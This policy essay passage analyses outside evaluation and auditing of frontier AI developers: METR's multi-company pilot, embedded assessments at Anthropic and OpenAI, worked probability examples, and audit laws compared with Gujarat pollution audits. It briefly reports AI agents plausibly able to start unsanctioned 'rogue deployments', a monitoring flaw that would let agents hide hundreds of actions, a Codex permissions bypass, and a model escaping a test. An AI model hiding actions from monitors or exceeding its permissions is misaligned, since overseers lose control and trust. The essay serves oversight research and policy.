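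OpenAI's standard terms from 2025 also gave it the final say over publication. For a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire, all under a nondisclosure agreement. METR disclosed at the top of its post about the results that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it. Lawyers can check a text for trade secrets, but it is harder to see why people responsible for the company's image should have to approve a safety evaluation.

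The Frontier Model Forum (2025) holds that developers may bring in outsiders at the times and depths most likely to give useful results. This is sensible advice for a developer that wants to learn something, but it is less reassuring to an outsider who suspects that the developer doesn't want to find out.

Evaluators don't need permission to test a model that anyone can download. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's past evaluations and marks three, all of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, as having "no company involvement". METR could publish whatever it found, but it presumably couldn't read training records or question the developers' engineers.

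### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026, METR tried a different arrangement. For its Frontier Risk Report, published that May, it assessed companies instead of single models. It examined whether AI agents working inside a developer could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. Between 16 February and 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also supplied private information about how they used AI, how they monitored it and how fast their research was moving.

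METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand strong security and monitoring. It expected that to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could use, and METR wrote the public report, which no company had the right to approve. As a courtesy, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, and it made small corrections in response to their comments. The four companies may have accepted having no veto because any one of them could have used it to hold up a report about the other three. A month later, METR again needed OpenAI's approval for the GPT-5.6 Sol post,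 so its terms didn't improve steadily.

Any company could also leave the pilot for any reason until it had approved its information for release. If a company left, METR would not reveal that it had taken part. Companies could also remove or anonymise anything non-public about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective call. Some details that supported METR's main claims were removed without a note.

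METR's need for good relations with the companies led to the silent exit and influenced which redactions it contested. METR also sometimes dropped unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little to do with the main question. A careful author might drop such claims anyway, and dropping them would distort the report only if METR held flattering claims to a lower standard.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which may have been a greater loss to readers. An official deciding where to look first would want to know which of the four had the weakest monitoring. METR stands by its conclusions, which were unflattering to the companies that stayed. But the finding applied to all four, so none had much reason to fear it.

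### Inside OpenAI after the breach

Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face breach. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days at OpenAI's offices, and that the company invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Between them, the three investigators had at most 18 working days on site.

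The investigators had far more material than they could read during their short visits. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. The investigators still found serious problems and produced a critical report, but the short visits made it harder to know what they had missed.

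At about the same time, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. The researchers worked from 21 July to 11 August. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. Another potential flaw would have let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, bypass security restrictions and act with all of its user's permissions.

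OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. It is normal practice to keep the details of a security hole private until it is fixed. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed the holes affecting its working safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes. OpenAI could also redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Security doesn't explain this restriction on disclosure, because saying that something was removed would help an attacker very little.

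### The September pledges and Anthropic's tiers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made their pledges of employee-like access on 12 September 2026. Later that month, Apollo Research welcomed the pledges in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) but warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if the evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

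"Employee-like" access is a loose standard, since most employees of a large company can't open most of its files. In October, METR proposed a tighter standard, quoted in Mother Jones, under which evaluators would ideally have the code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have, including training code. METR also asked developers to allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

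The negotiations were difficult. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, though a person familiar with Anthropic's talks said the company had recently become more open. On 15 October, a day after METR published its requests, Anthropic announced three tiers of access:

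- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, and they can challenge the redactions in public.
- The third tier has similar publication rights and adds employee-like access.

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Its "employee-like" access means that six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with these six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider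 giving SecureBio broader rights afterwards.

Press accounts differ on how Anthropic restricts customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Reuters describes them as off limits to METR, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes them as material Anthropic can remove from a report. The distinction matters most for architecture, because an evaluator who has read about a model's design can say whether it makes the model more dangerous, even if she can't publish the details.

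Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks. METR's inspectors also work inside the company, but they lack comparable authority because Anthropic, unlike a bank, can end their stay.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors have different jobs and terms.

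Apollo Research's stay at OpenAI is the longest of those with a stated length. It will examine four claims about models working against their developers: that training didn't encourage it, that strong tests don't bring it out, that it hasn't happened inside OpenAI, and that a model's reasoning would reveal it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can read relevant code, datasets and training results, and question intermediate versions of models. OpenAI may withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not simply because it is unfavourable.

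OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that follow-up questions about confidential information have to go through the company. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can report this if the logs show the gap. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for confirmation, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the deal.

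METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed during the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. METR will set its own priorities within that run. But in a footnote that thezvi quotes, OpenAI acknowledged that this assessment is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company. The two sides had not yet agreed on the scope of a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

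Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks judging how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions in unusual detail. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides each request. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Readers can therefore learn from a refusal, which they couldn't do under OpenAI's 2025 terms.

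Goodfire will analyse training runs mainly for OpenAI's own staff. It says it will have "deep access" to internal models and systems, a phrase Mother Jones criticises as vague.

The first table compares what evaluators may see. "Not reported" means neither the parties' announcements nor the press accounts named above state the term.

| Arrangement | Duration | Systems open | Staff they may question |
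|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 terms | Usually a short period before release | Early and near-final models | Not reported |
| METR, four-company pilot | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Best internal models, raw reasoning, private information about AI use | Companies answered a questionnaire |
| Anthropic, first tier | Not reported | Material for a narrow review | Not reported |
| Anthropic, second tier | Not reported | More than the first tier | Not reported |
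| Anthropic, third tier | Not reported | Roughly what its risk assessment teams see | Employees generally |
| OpenAI, Apollo | Four months | Agreed models and periods; code, training data, checkpoints | Those OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others |
| OpenAI, METR | Not reported | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Not reported |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
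| OpenAI, Goodfire | Not reported | Models during training | OpenAI's researchers are its main audience |

The second table compares what they may publish.

| Arrangement | What the developer can remove | Can the evaluator disclose the removal? | Does the developer approve publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 terms | Whatever it won't approve | Not reported | Yes |
| METR, four-company pilot | Its own non-public information | Yes | No |
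| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Sensitive information; public sees only a summary | No | Not reported |
| Anthropic, first tier | Whatever it won't approve | Not reported | Yes |
| Anthropic, second tier | Some information | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, third tier | Narrow categories | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, Apollo | Confidential information, including evidence | Yes | Only for what employees say |
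| OpenAI, METR | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Yes, if it affected the conclusions | No, but it sees the report first |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

METR appears in both companies' programmes, so its skill and reputation can't explain why Anthropic gives it so much wider access. The developers' preferences must account for most of the difference. OpenAI may also have been more cautious about what outsiders could write because it expected to be in court. California's attorney general was investigating the company and sued it on the day it announced the pilots.

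### What a clean report is worth

These terms affect how much a reader can learn from an evaluation that reports no serious problem. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 AI systems have a serious flaw, and that an evaluator with good access finds 80% of the flaws and never reports one that isn't there. It finds 240 of the flawed systems and misses 60. The 700 sound systems also get clean reports, which makes 760 in total, so a system with a clean report has about an 8% chance of being flawed.

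If bargaining over the text softens half of the 240 findings until readers can't recognise them, another 120 flawed systems get reports that look clean. The chance that a system with a clean-looking report is flawed then rises to 180 in 880, or about 20%.

Narrow access can do as much damage as softened findings. An evaluator with only enough access to find 40% of the flaws also misses 180 of them, and its clean reports leave the same 20% chance that a flaw remains. Narrow access is probably worse for safety, because a developer that has softened a finding knows about the flaw and can fix it, whereas nobody knows about a flaw that the evaluator had no chance to find.

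Short testing windows have the same effect. Suppose the evaluator needs 20 working days to find 80% of the flaws, and has the same chance each day of finding any remaining flaw. In five days it finds only about a third of the flaws, and there is still a 22% chance of a flaw after a clean report.

Withdrawals can be more informative than reports. Suppose every company withdraws if the evaluator finds a flaw, and a fifth of the rest withdraw for an innocent reason, such as a staff shortage. Then 392 companies withdraw, 240 because of a finding and 152 for other reasons. The evaluator missed a flaw in 12 of those 152, so 252 of the 392 systems are flawed. A reader who knows that a company withdrew should therefore put the chance of a serious flaw at 64%.

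A silent exit hides this. All 608 reports that appear are clean, and a reader who didn't know about the exits might think that evaluators almost never find anything. As in Dye's model, she also can't learn much from a missing report. If another 1,000 systems never entered the exercise and 300 of those are flawed, 552 of the 1,392 systems without a report have a flaw, about 40%. METR's report names four participants, but under its terms a fifth could have joined and left without readers knowing.

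A note about redactions puts little burden on a developer and helps readers a lot. Suppose again that the developer removes half of the 240 findings, but the evaluator can say that redactions affected its conclusions. The developer also removes real trade secrets in a fifth of the 760 cases without a finding, and those reports carry the same note. When a report has a note but states no flaw, there is then a 49% chance that a flaw exists. When a report has no note and states no flaw, the chance is back to 8%.

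| What the reader sees | Chance of a serious flaw |
|---|---|
| No information | 30% |
| Clean report, full access and free publication | 8% |
| Clean report, half of findings softened | 20% |
| Clean report, access too narrow to find more than 40% of flaws | 20% |
| Clean report after 5 days instead of 20 | 22% |
| No stated flaw, but a note about redactions | 49% |
| Known withdrawal | 64% |

Real evaluations rarely end in a simple pass or fail, and nobody knows the true share of flawed systems, but the order of the rows doesn't depend much on the assumed 30%. That order also suggests that a company with a serious flaw would most prefer a redaction that nobody may mention, then a redaction with a note, then an open withdrawal, and last a published finding. Developers with nothing to hide should therefore be willing to let evaluators mention redactions, because this distinguishes them from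 developers that do have something to hide.

More evaluators would help if they examined the same thing independently. Two clean reports from evaluators who each find 80% of flaws would leave less than a 2% chance of a flaw. But OpenAI's four assessors are examining different things, so four clean reports from them could not be combined this way.

### Trade secrets and departing staff

Developers have real reasons to restrict what outsiders see. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, the way a developer rewards a model during training can be a valuable secret, but it is also some of the best evidence about whether the developer has taught the model to cheat.

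Companies also worry that evaluators will take what they learn to a competitor. Suppose a training method is worth $500 million as long as rivals don't have it, and each outsider who learns it has a one in a thousand chance of passing it on. The developer's expected loss from six evaluators is then $3 million. If 200 of its own staff know the method and are equally likely to leak it, the expected loss from them is $100 million, so the evaluators add little to the total risk. Each evaluator may be riskier than each employee, though, because an organisation like METR works inside competing companies, while an employee usually has shares that would lose value if the secret got out.

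Security is a third concern, particularly for a company whose models have already escaped from a test. But it is as much a reason to embed evaluators as a reason not to. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators working on the developer's premises, under stronger security controls, can see more than they could through an outside connection. The summer pilot at OpenAI worked this way, with escorts and company devices.

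Each of these concerns has a fairly specific remedy. Redaction keeps secrets out of published reports, and controlled devices make it harder to copy files. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots include cooling-off periods, a term that usually means a wait before someone can take a job on the other side. Developers don't need to approve an evaluator's conclusions to address any of these concerns. Anthropic, which presumably has secrets as valuable as OpenAI's, gave up its veto over METR.

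It is harder to justify the rule that stops Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI may not want rivals to learn what its next model can do, which is a reasonable concern about capability scores, but the rule also covers findings about deception. Outsiders can test released models themselves, so the ban applies to the models about which the public has no other source of information. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes there directly. This should help the committee, which otherwise depends on executives for its information, but the public still has to trust the committee.

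### How far the pilots fall short

Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee. Critics of the programme have mostly said the same of all four pilots. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging system OpenAI's staff use. She argued that employees "help you find your blind spots".

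The agents' messages that puzzled an OpenAI team in May, before the Hugging Face breach, support her argument. Colleagues are likely to mention an observation like that in a chat before anyone formally records it. An assessor who saw only the records OpenAI had agreed to share, and could question only the people it had selected, might never hear of it.

OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. But if one of those employees approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would probably deter an employee who wanted to report something about her managers, especially after the dismissals in October. The three dismissed researchers all criticised the terms and argued that the structure makes it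 easy for OpenAI to hide things.

thezvi objects that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable, and the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whom he quotes, considers the projects reasonable as a first step. Their complaint is about the gap between the pilots and Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord of September, and thezvi notes that it didn't mention the earlier and stronger pledge.

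Before either company had announced terms, Charnock and colleagues proposed a more detailed standard. They recommended continuously assessing how a developer monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Apollo's two reports in four months would be frequent enough, but neither its pilot nor Transluce's is continuous. Alignment gets most of the attention. Monitoring gets some, and will get more if METR and OpenAI agree on the second assessment. None of the four focuses mainly on agents' permissions, although the flaw in Codex that METR and Redwood found in the summer was a permissions problem.

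OpenAI and Transluce hope to start a project of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would give Transluce broader access, including information about how OpenAI uses its test results when it decides whether to release a model. The project may be the most useful test of OpenAI's intentions, because evaluators who can see only the tests can't tell whether anyone acted on the results. The two sides have not settled the details.

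## Audits required by law or pledge

Nearly all outside testing so far has happened because a developer agreed to it. From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to have an independent audit every year, and other governments have adopted or proposed their own requirements. Such an audit checks a company's safety practices against a written standard, and the auditor may never test a model. A developer with a legal duty to be audited can't skip the audit, but it may still choose and pay its auditor. The best evidence on how much this arrangement matters comes from audits of factory pollution.

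### The Gujarat experiment

Since the 1990s the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to have an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired its own auditor, who measured its smoke and waste water and reported the readings to the state regulator. In a two-year trial with the regulator, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed the system at 233 plants, which they picked at random from a group of 473. The other 240 carried on as before. There were four changes:

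- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Other technical staff went back to some plants, also at random, and repeated the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings.

The old audits were almost worthless to the regulator. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just under the limit. Out of 1,000 such plants, 590 would break the limit and the auditors would report at most 70 of them. Of the 930 plants with a clean report, at least 520, or 56%, would still be over the limit, which is close to the 59% rate for all plants.

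Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was over. The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the cut came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of action by the regulator. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from their incentives rather than a change in their skill or character.

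Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how well random assignment would have worked without the re-checks, or the re-checks without central payment. But *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), which reports another experiment by the same four economists, suggests that more checking isn't enough. They doubled how often the regulator's own inspectors visited some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, apparently because the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves.

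### What carries over to AI

Chimney emissions have a legal limit, and two technicians using the same equipment should get nearly the same reading. A model's safety score is harder to reproduce because it depends on how hard the tester tried. If two honest testers score a model out of 100, and each one's error has a standard deviation of 10 points, their scores will differ by more than 10 points about 48% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2 points, as a good meter might have, they would almost never differ by that much.

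Accuracy bonuses for AI auditors would therefore depend largely on luck. If the bonus required a result within 10 points of the re-check, an honest auditor would miss it about half the time. She could improve her chances by reporting what she expected the second tester to find, which would defeat the purpose of having two testers.

Re-checks would work better for facts about a company's procedures. Two people who read the same logs should agree on whether a monitoring system was running on a given day. AI models are also easier to re-check than factory emissions in one respect, because a developer can keep the exact version of a model that an auditor examined, while emissions change from day to day. But the facts two auditors can agree on may not be the ones that matter most, because a company can follow all its procedures and still miss a danger that nobody has thought of.

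Random assignment also requires auditors who can do each other's work. Pollution auditors mostly can, but the few dozen organisations that evaluate AI models tend to specialise, so a simple lottery could assign a group of biologists to inspect network security. A lottery within each speciality might have only two or three entrants, some with business ties to the developer.

One benefit of a shortage of auditors is that it helps them stay independent. If a developer must have an audit by a fixed date and the only three qualified auditors are all busy, it can't easily dismiss one for being strict. In the earlier example based on DeAngelo's model, honesty was more profitable for the auditor once the chance of losing the client fell below 10%. A legal duty to be audited could reduce the chance to that level at first. But guaranteed demand would also attract new firms, some of which might compete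 by being lenient.

The regulator in Gujarat also had pollution limits to enforce. Once it had a truthful reading, it could punish a plant that exceeded them, which is presumably why truthful readings led to cleaner air. No law limits how good a model may be at hacking, so an honest audit of an AI developer has to compare its conduct with something else, usually promises the developer wrote itself.

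### The Illinois law

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires an annual outside audit of developers that have revenue above $500 million a year and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large developers. It is the first to require such an audit.

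Under the Illinois law, the audited company hires and pays the auditor, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The payment can't depend on the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. These rules protect the auditor's fee for this year's work, but the developer can still hire a different auditor next year.

The Act doesn't define a financial interest. Anthropic's $1 million investment in Goodfire would surely count, and would stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic. It is less clear whether Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic or the free model use that METR accepts would count. The ban would do little to make auditors independent if it covered small shareholdings but not large contracts.

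The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's safety rules, mainly the requirement to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the use of models inside the company, but the developer decides how strict to be on each. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards.

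In the earlier example, a developer that gains half the benefit of its tests does 10 a year. If it promises 15 in its framework and an adverse audit would cost it £15,000 for each missing test, it will do all 15. But it could instead lower the promise to 10 and pass the audit without doing any more testing. The Act requires it to publish such a change within 30 days and justify it, which may be awkward for a well-known company, but no official has to approve the change.

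The penalties are modest too. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The smallest company the audit rule covers would lose at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a first violation.

The Illinois rules on information are stronger. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published, but the developer can make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises and forbid notes or copies. The lead auditor must sign a report that describes any material departures from the rules, the methods used and the auditor's conflicts of interest. The developer must publish the report within 30 days. It can redact material but must describe what kind it removed and why, as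 far as secrecy allows. Readers of an Illinois report should therefore know when something is missing, unlike readers of METR and Redwood's summary of OpenAI's monitoring.

A yearly duty also prevents companies from withdrawing silently, as METR allowed in its four-company pilot. Nor can a covered developer protect itself by staying silent, as companies do in Dye's model, because everyone will know that it should have an audit report, and a missing one will look like a violation. But a developer could still sound out several audit firms and hire the one that seemed easiest to satisfy. Clive Lennox found signs of this among British companies in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000). He estimated what opinions they would have received if they had made the opposite choice about changing auditors, and concluded that they had obtained better ones by shopping.

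The state will have few ways to catch a lenient auditor. The audit rules don't provide for anyone to repeat part of the work, and the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency receive a copy redacted by the developer. The auditor has to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but standards for this kind of work are still at an early stage, so the first auditors may in effect write them.

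Developers had some influence on these terms. Rewind 93.5, a local radio station, reports that lawmakers amended the bill to address concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others about auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of company secrets. Another amendment makes large developers pay fees towards the cost of administering the Act, and a similar levy could have paid for the audits.

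### California's registers of auditors

California has done roughly the reverse, regulating the auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. The companies they assess may pay them at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the scheme voluntary.

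A developer might still want such an audit because of a clause about lawsuits. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider that an auditor examined the system under a recognised standard, although this doesn't settle the case. If a developer faces a $100 million claim and an audit cuts its chance of losing from 20% to 15%, the audit is worth $5 million to it, probably more than the fee. A lenient audit might be worth just as much if the court couldn't tell the difference.

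The state can prevent some of this by suspending or ending an auditor's designation. The agency must prepare procedures for doing so that consider conflicts of interest, misleading reports, poor records and other faults. This makes hiding a finding riskier, since an auditor without a designation would lose much of its value to every client. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the subject well, but they will help choose standards for auditors of their own employers.

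The second law creates a public register. According to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit without registering from 2029, and anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. Auditors may not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, or look for a job with a client while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The later summary mentions only the ban during the audit, which is much weaker protection against the favours that Cornaggia and colleagues found among credit-rating analysts.

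| | Is an audit compulsory? | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who checks the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Yes | The plant | The plant | No routine re-checks |
| Gujarat, trial | Yes | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Technical staff who repeat some readings |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Yes | The developer | The developer | No re-checks in the audit rules |
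| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The developer | The developer | A state agency, which can remove auditors from its lists |

Neither California nor Illinois requires developers to undergo an audit by an auditor they did not choose. A developer could use a California-designated auditor for its Illinois audit, and its customers might ask it to.

### The European code, a federal bill and the Accord

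The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers an optional way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose risks on a large scale. They are exempt if the model is similar to, or safer than, another that has already been through the process, or if they looked for evaluators early on, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't find any.

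The exception for a failed search is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it also gives developers a reason to offer poor terms. If a developer offers three days of access and a small fee, the best evaluators may decline, and the developer can then say that its search failed.

The AI Act itself provides something closer to the Gujarat re-checks. The European Commission can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's information isn't enough or the Commission suspects a serious risk. It can also demand access to the model. These powers took effect in August 2026, along with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million. Even a few evaluations can matter, because a developer that chose a lenient evaluator can't be sure that a stricter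 one won't follow.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require large developers to have an annual compliance audit and to write frameworks that meet minimum requirements, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its two main sponsors. Daniel King, of the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, says licensed verification organisations would also judge whether each very large developer's framework, if properly followed, is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. Under this plan, a developer couldn't pass merely by promising less, as it can in Illinois. King considers the bill the most promising federal proposal so far because it can adapt as knowledge improves.

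But licensing hasn't always kept auditors strict. American regulators had recognised the main credit-rating agencies since 1975, and the agencies still inflated CDO ratings for the banks that chose and paid them. The bill's effect would depend heavily on whether a developer could pick its own verifier from the licensed list. The bill is also far from becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to committee on 23 July, and it was still there in September. PolicyRisk, which summarises bills, says the first audits would come within a year of enactment for companies already large enough to qualify.

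The White House Accord has already taken effect, but nobody can enforce it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Each promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. A company that breaks its promise faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. That could deter companies strongly or not at all, depending on his other priorities.

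OpenAI counts its embedded assessments towards the Accord, but they aren't audits as Illinois defines them, because none of them checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments. An Illinois auditor will have to check this, though its report may contain little about how dangerous the models are. A developer could meet the requirements of both the Accord and Illinois law, and an outsider might still not know whether its commitments were strict enough for its models.

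### Other ways to choose and pay auditors

Brundage and colleagues proposed fuller audits in January 2026, before Illinois and California passed their audit laws. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use, its computer security and how executives make safety decisions. They would review the company again after a serious incident or a major release, because an audit of a changing system can go out of date within days.

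They also proposed four assurance levels to show readers how much to trust an audit. At the lowest level, which they equate with current best practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a single system. The next level involves more private information and fewer assumptions, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. They accept that nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

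They want auditors to stay independent by disclosing their financial relationships and working under standard terms, which would make it harder for a developer to shop for a favourable auditor. People moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before starting their new jobs. They also suggest a nonprofit to check the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron's collapse to inspect accounting firms.

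The PCAOB's record gives this idea some support. Some foreign governments refused to let it inspect auditors in their countries, so Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors who faced inspection with those who did not. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), he found that auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Inspections may also have reduced the number of auditors. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox, in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011), counted more than 600 small firms that left the market for public-company audits after the reform. These tended to be the weaker firms. AI evaluation has far fewer organisations than accounting, so it could less easily absorb such losses.

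The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has also published its own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. Such a standard could help evaluators negotiate with developers, because an evaluator can refuse bad terms by pointing to a rule that its competitors also follow. It helps much less if the developer can find an evaluator that hasn't adopted it. The Illinois Act's reference to accepted standards could make AEF-1 or a similar standard harder to avoid, though the Act doesn't name one.

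Inspections and common standards still let the developer choose its auditor. Pooled funding would remove that choice if auditors were assigned. Developers would pay into a fund, and an independent body would use it to hire an auditor for each of them, much as in Gujarat. If the developer has no say in who audits it next year, an adverse report no longer carries the $3 million cost in the earlier example, and an expected penalty of $1 million for hiding the finding is enough to make honest reporting more profitable.

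The fund would have to be compulsory. Suppose five developers each contribute $10 million a year and any of them can leave. A harsh report that creates a 20% chance of one developer leaving would cost the fund an expected $2 million for each year the developer would stay away. The fund's managers would then have their own reason to prefer gentle auditors. Developers could also bargain over the rules before joining.

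Pooling also doesn't address an evaluator's other business with the developer. Accenture could receive its audit fee from a neutral fund and still worry about its other work with Anthropic, which in the earlier example added $4 million to the cost of a harsh report. The evaluators' open letter addresses this by ruling out embedded evaluators that have other significant business with the developer. Both proposals are needed because the letter's rule doesn't address the audit fee.

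The United States came close to assigning credit-rating agencies in this way. In May 2010 the Senate voted for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have had a board choose which agency gave each new structured bond, such as a CDO, its first rating. In the final Dodd-Frank Act, Congress replaced this with an order to study the idea, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never introduced such a system. One objection was that agencies have less reason to improve when their work is assigned, because better ratings won't win them more customers. In Gujarat, pay for accuracy dealt with that objection. Such pay would be much harder to use for AI evaluators, because their honest results can differ so widely. The body that assigns the work would have to judge quality another way, perhaps by having experts review past reports.

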